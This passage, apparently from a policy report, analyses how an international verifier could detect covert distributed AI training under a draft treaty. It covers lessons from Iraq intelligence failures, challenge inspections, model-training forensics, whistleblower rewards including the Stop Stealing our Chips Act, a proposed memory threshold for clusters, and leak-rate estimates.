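Satellite photographs also provided evidence against the story. They showed a wall across the route the lorries supposedly used to enter one building, but analysts explained it away as a possible Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited the building and found the wall three days after Powell's speech, when the story was already part of the public case for war.

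In the 1980s, analysts overlooked Iraq's real enrichment method because they thought it obsolete. In 2002, they accepted reports of laboratories that did not exist because they already believed that Iraq was hiding biological weapons. In both cases, they relied too much on whether a claim fitted their expectations. A verifier could guard against this by writing down, before looking for confirmation, what would show a tip to be false. For the technician's report, that might be a landlord who has never rented out the room, or an electricity bill too small for two servers.

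Curveball's claims were only one of several reasons for the war, so he was not responsible for all the harm it caused. A false tip about a computing network would usually do less harm. It would use up one of the year's inspections, expose a lawful owner's secrets and make the accused state less willing to cooperate next time. The harm would be far greater if other states responded with sanctions or force before anyone had checked the tip.

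An international verifier could easily be in the same position as the American analysts. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies protect their sources, so the verifier may receive only a summary and be unable to question the person who supplied the information. The verifier should count two governments' summaries as two confirmations only if it can establish that they come from different people.

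### Getting inspectors into the building

The draft treaty's challenge inspections have a close precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. According to Scher, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no state has ever done so. A state that requests an inspection is openly accusing another member, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

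The convention's inspections are also too slow for computing sites. A host can keep inspectors outside the site's inner perimeter for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. A chemical plant is hard to clear in that time and may retain traces of what it made, but two servers fit in a van, and inspectors could learn little from the empty room about what the servers had been doing. A treaty on AI would need to give inspectors access within hours, or at least the right to watch the exits from the moment of the request.

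Rahman cites a different precedent, the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022. The New START treaty let each side inspect places that the other had declared, and the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. They show that rivals will admit each other's inspectors to sensitive sites, but not that either would let them search an undeclared office building.

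If the suspect is a private company, the local police can search its premises with an ordinary warrant. For cases where other countries don't trust the local authorities, Scher proposes an international warrant, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. This would help if a government were reluctant to investigate its own companies, but a government that ran the network itself could still refuse to allow the search.

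Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as reason to presume that the state has something to hide, as in nuclear inspections. Other states would then have grounds to act, but they would not learn from the refusal how many sites there are or how far the training has got.

### Ruling out the innocent explanation

Suppose inspectors enter one of the rooms the technician described and find sixteen H100s. The owner could say that the chips run a chatbot for a hotel chain or belong to a small research firm. Either use would be lawful under the draft treaty and would involve the same chips, electricity supply and internet line as a forbidden run. The discovery confirms the technician's description but hardly helps inspectors tell whether the chips' use is lawful.

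Inspectors would do better to test the owner's explanation. A chatbot service has customers, invoices and records of conversations. A research firm has staff who can explain their experiments, and Scher notes that researchers tend to leave a paper trail because they need to record what they have tried. Baker and colleagues recommend asking whether the claimed activity makes sense for the organisation, so a hotel chain would have to explain why it needed 40 such rooms. A false explanation would not prove that a forbidden run was taking place, but it would justify inspecting more rooms.

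The best evidence would be on the machines, such as a model that has had more training than the chips in the room could have supplied. Rahman uses the standard estimate that training takes about six operations per internal value of the model for each piece of text (token) it processes. A model with 91 billion values that had processed 5 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Sixteen H100s need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so other chips must have done most of the training. The owner might have downloaded a published model, so inspectors would need to compare it with those already available. The owner would find it much harder to explain an unfinished, unpublished model.

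Inspectors could also try to repeat part of the training. Baker and colleagues describe this method for checking declared data centres. The owner hands over saved versions of the model and the data used between them, and the verifier repeats that part of the training to see whether the result matches. The method could also reveal distributed training, because if a site regularly averages its results with those of other sites, its model will change at each exchange in ways that the local data cannot reproduce. Small differences in how chips round numbers can prevent an exact match even when a site trains alone, but averaging would probably have a much larger effect. Nobody appears to have tested the method for this purpose.

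Finding the same unfinished model at two addresses would be even stronger evidence, because using two full-sized sites for one training run is itself a breach of the draft treaty. This is another reason to inspect several suspected rooms on the same day. Shared payments, deliveries or repair staff could support the finding, but a lawful chain of server rooms would have those too.

Lawful owners will object to strangers reading their files. Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive data on a computer that both sides have secured and giving inspectors little more than a yes or no. That would make inspections easier to accept, but they think the technical methods need much more research. Until then, inspectors would depend more on what people tell them.

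### Paying, protecting and interviewing insiders

The usual model for paying whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps it collect. Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at about $600 million.

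Under the same rule, if a company were fined $31 million, the hardware cost of Rahman's 34-site network, an informant could get between $3.1 million and $9.3 million. For the two-site network that would break the proposed ban, the award would be between $160,000 and $480,000. If a state ran the network and refused to pay any penalty, the informant would get nothing, because the award is a percentage of the fine collected. An international scheme would therefore need a fund that paid fixed rewards whether or not anyone collected a fine.

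Rewards also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the allegation. In the earlier example, if rewards doubled the number of false reports and produced five times as many true ones, the share of true reports would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, but the verifier would have to run the same checks on twice as many reports.

For staff in a dictatorship, safety may matter more than money. Scher proposes guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Khidhir Hamza's refusal to go to Jordan without his family suggests that an offer to the employee alone might fail. But asylum helps only people who can leave, and if an employee vanishes with their entire family, the programme's leaders may guess what has happened and start moving equipment.

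Regular interviews could reach people who would never take that risk. Baker and colleagues warn that secure internet services may not protect employees whose employer films them or has tampered with their computers. They propose that employers send all relevant staff on periodic visits to a building the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so an employee who reported a violation would not stand out. People who did not intend to reveal anything might still give inconsistent answers.

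Interviewing AI researchers need not take many staff. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance frontier AI. If 20,000 of them each had two half-hour interviews a year, that would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. Interviewing everyone who handles chips would be much harder, since the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees.

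The arrangement relies on the verifier knowing whom to interview. Whoever runs a covert network is very unlikely to disclose its technicians. Known researchers are a better target because they have public careers, and former colleagues may notice if several of them suddenly stop publishing. The interviews must also be private. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee them to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but if that country were running the secret programme, a whistleblower would not want its official in the room.

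### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The nearest thing to a reward scheme for AI violations is the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress to pay people who report illegal exports, including those of AI chips. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and pay informants, including foreigners, 10 to 30 per cent of any fines it collected. The bill excludes people on certain American sanctions and export blacklists, but apparently not employees of blacklisted companies, who may be the best-placed witnesses.

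Several provisions deal with false reports. Informants who want an award would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. The department could bar people who repeatedly sent reports that it found not credible, and those who knowingly lied would lose their protection against retaliation. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. That is only 8 per cent of the roughly two years that a covert run might last under an agreement, but almost half of the four-and-a-half-month limit at today's pace of AI progress.

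The bill might discourage the confirmation that a verifier most needs, because it rewards only "original information" that the department does not already have from another source. A second technician who independently described the same 40 rooms might get nothing, even though the second report would make the first far more believable. A scheme for AI training should also pay for confirmation.

The bill would let informants report anonymously through a lawyer, although the department could require their names before paying them. Employees who lost their jobs for reporting could sue for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. These rights would be of little use to a technician in a country where American courts have no power.

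The bill does not appear to be law yet. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives (Ripon Advance, *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*). A House committee had approved its own version in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and Kean proposed attaching the bill to a larger House bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). A July news report listed three other chip bills as likely additions to the Senate's annual defence bill (reproduced in Office of Sen. Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Lawmakers were still trying to add chip measures to the year-end defence package on 3 December, but it is unclear from the article reporting this whether this bill was among them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

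The law, if it passes, will cover exports but not training runs, so it would not apply to a programme that bought its chips legally at home. Rahman recommends a parallel scheme for unauthorised training.

### A memory limit that multiplies sites

An agreement can also make tips more likely by forcing a violator to use more sites. The draft treaty's original threshold of 16 H100-equivalents was based only on a cluster's computing speed. Rahman found that this left a gap, because some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory. For example, 50 A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory, compared with 1,280 GB.

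Memory matters because each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model, along with the data needed to adjust it. Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory. This would cut the largest model that an unregistered site could train from 240 billion internal values to about 91 billion. A violator could then give a small model far more training than suits its size, which wastes much of the computing, or split a larger model between sites, which means sending much more data over slow connections. Rahman therefore expects a violator to need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

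How extra sites affect the risk of exposure depends on who is likely to notice them. The next table applies the earlier formula to 34 sites and to five times as many, assuming 200 aware people in the core and a two-year run. The first two rows use the FBI leak rate and count only insiders. The last row counts only outsiders and assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of exposure through each site.

| Source of risk | 34 sites | 170 sites |
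|---|---|---|
| Insiders, 2 aware people per site | 12% | 23% |
| Insiders, 0.05 aware people per site | 9% | 10% |
| Outsiders | 7% | 29% |

Rahman expects the limit to make whistleblower schemes more effective, but it will do so only if enough people at the added sites understand what they are part of. Otherwise, the limit mainly increases the chance that landlords, power companies or inspectors expose the programme.

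The limit would also not affect some violations. In Rahman's results, the two-site network that breaks the proposed ban already complies with the limit, because it uses H100s with exactly 1,280 GB at each site. The two largest networks, with 2,880 and 4,706 sites, also comply. The networks in between, from 7 to 625 sites, use chips with more memory and would have to change. Parshall's estimates suggest that the limit would have a smaller effect, requiring a little over twice as many sites for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

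The rule would place little burden on lawful owners. Rahman points out that ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip servers have well under 1,280 GB. The rule is worth having because it closes a gap for medium-sized networks, even if it does nothing about the smallest.

### How far to rely on insiders

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier should expect from whistleblowers. Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private violators because a dispersed network needs a large workforce. He gives them a low rating against states because a scheme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders working for another country's government. Both ratings are judgements unsupported by detection rates.

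Baker and colleagues are less sure. They call the reliability of methods based on people "unclear" because it depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are, and a violator could use a small group of carefully vetted staff. They also say whistleblowing could be effective against training spread over many small clusters, which would probably involve many accomplices. They base this on earlier research, 18 interviews with experts and the number of people credited with building well-known models. Their study deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it offers little reassurance about a violation that needs only 32 chips.

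Scher's paper of June 2026 appears more pessimistic. It finds that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only conspicuous inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs few of them. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers could have made about half of the advances used in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s. Yet Scher also thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. These claims are compatible because the best available method may still miss most violations.

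Scher is also writing about a different activity, research by small teams. A team with eight chips can work in one room, so the number of sites does not help a verifier. A network of 2,880 sites has rents, repairs and deliveries that such a team does not. Scher's pessimism therefore applies much more to small violations, and to research that makes later runs cheaper, than to a very large dispersed run.

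The leak-rate model shows what would have to be true for Rahman's ratings to be right. A 101-site network with travelling technicians has about 288 aware staff, or 576 person-years over two years. The chance that one of them exposes it is 0.6 per cent at the low rate of 10 leaks per million person-years, 13 per cent at the middle rate of 250 and 94 per cent at the high rate of 5,000. An even chance of exposure would require a rate of about 1,200, or one person in 830 each year.

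At a private company that started from the middle rate, rewards and safe reporting channels would need to make leaks about five times as common to reach that level. Nobody has shown that they can, but it is reasonable to hope so where employees can talk to a lawyer and won't be jailed for it. In a closed state that started from the low rate, leaks would need to become 120 times as common. Iraq went ten years without an insider publicly exposing its programme, which suggests that Rahman's low rating for states is right, although the defections of 1991 show how quickly a political shock can change people's willingness to talk.

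Automation would make the task harder in both settings. If it cut the core to 30 people, more than 1% of the network's staff who know about the programme would have to expose it each year to give the verifier an even chance of discovering it. With so few potential informants, a verifier would do better to focus on tracking chips than on raising the rewards.
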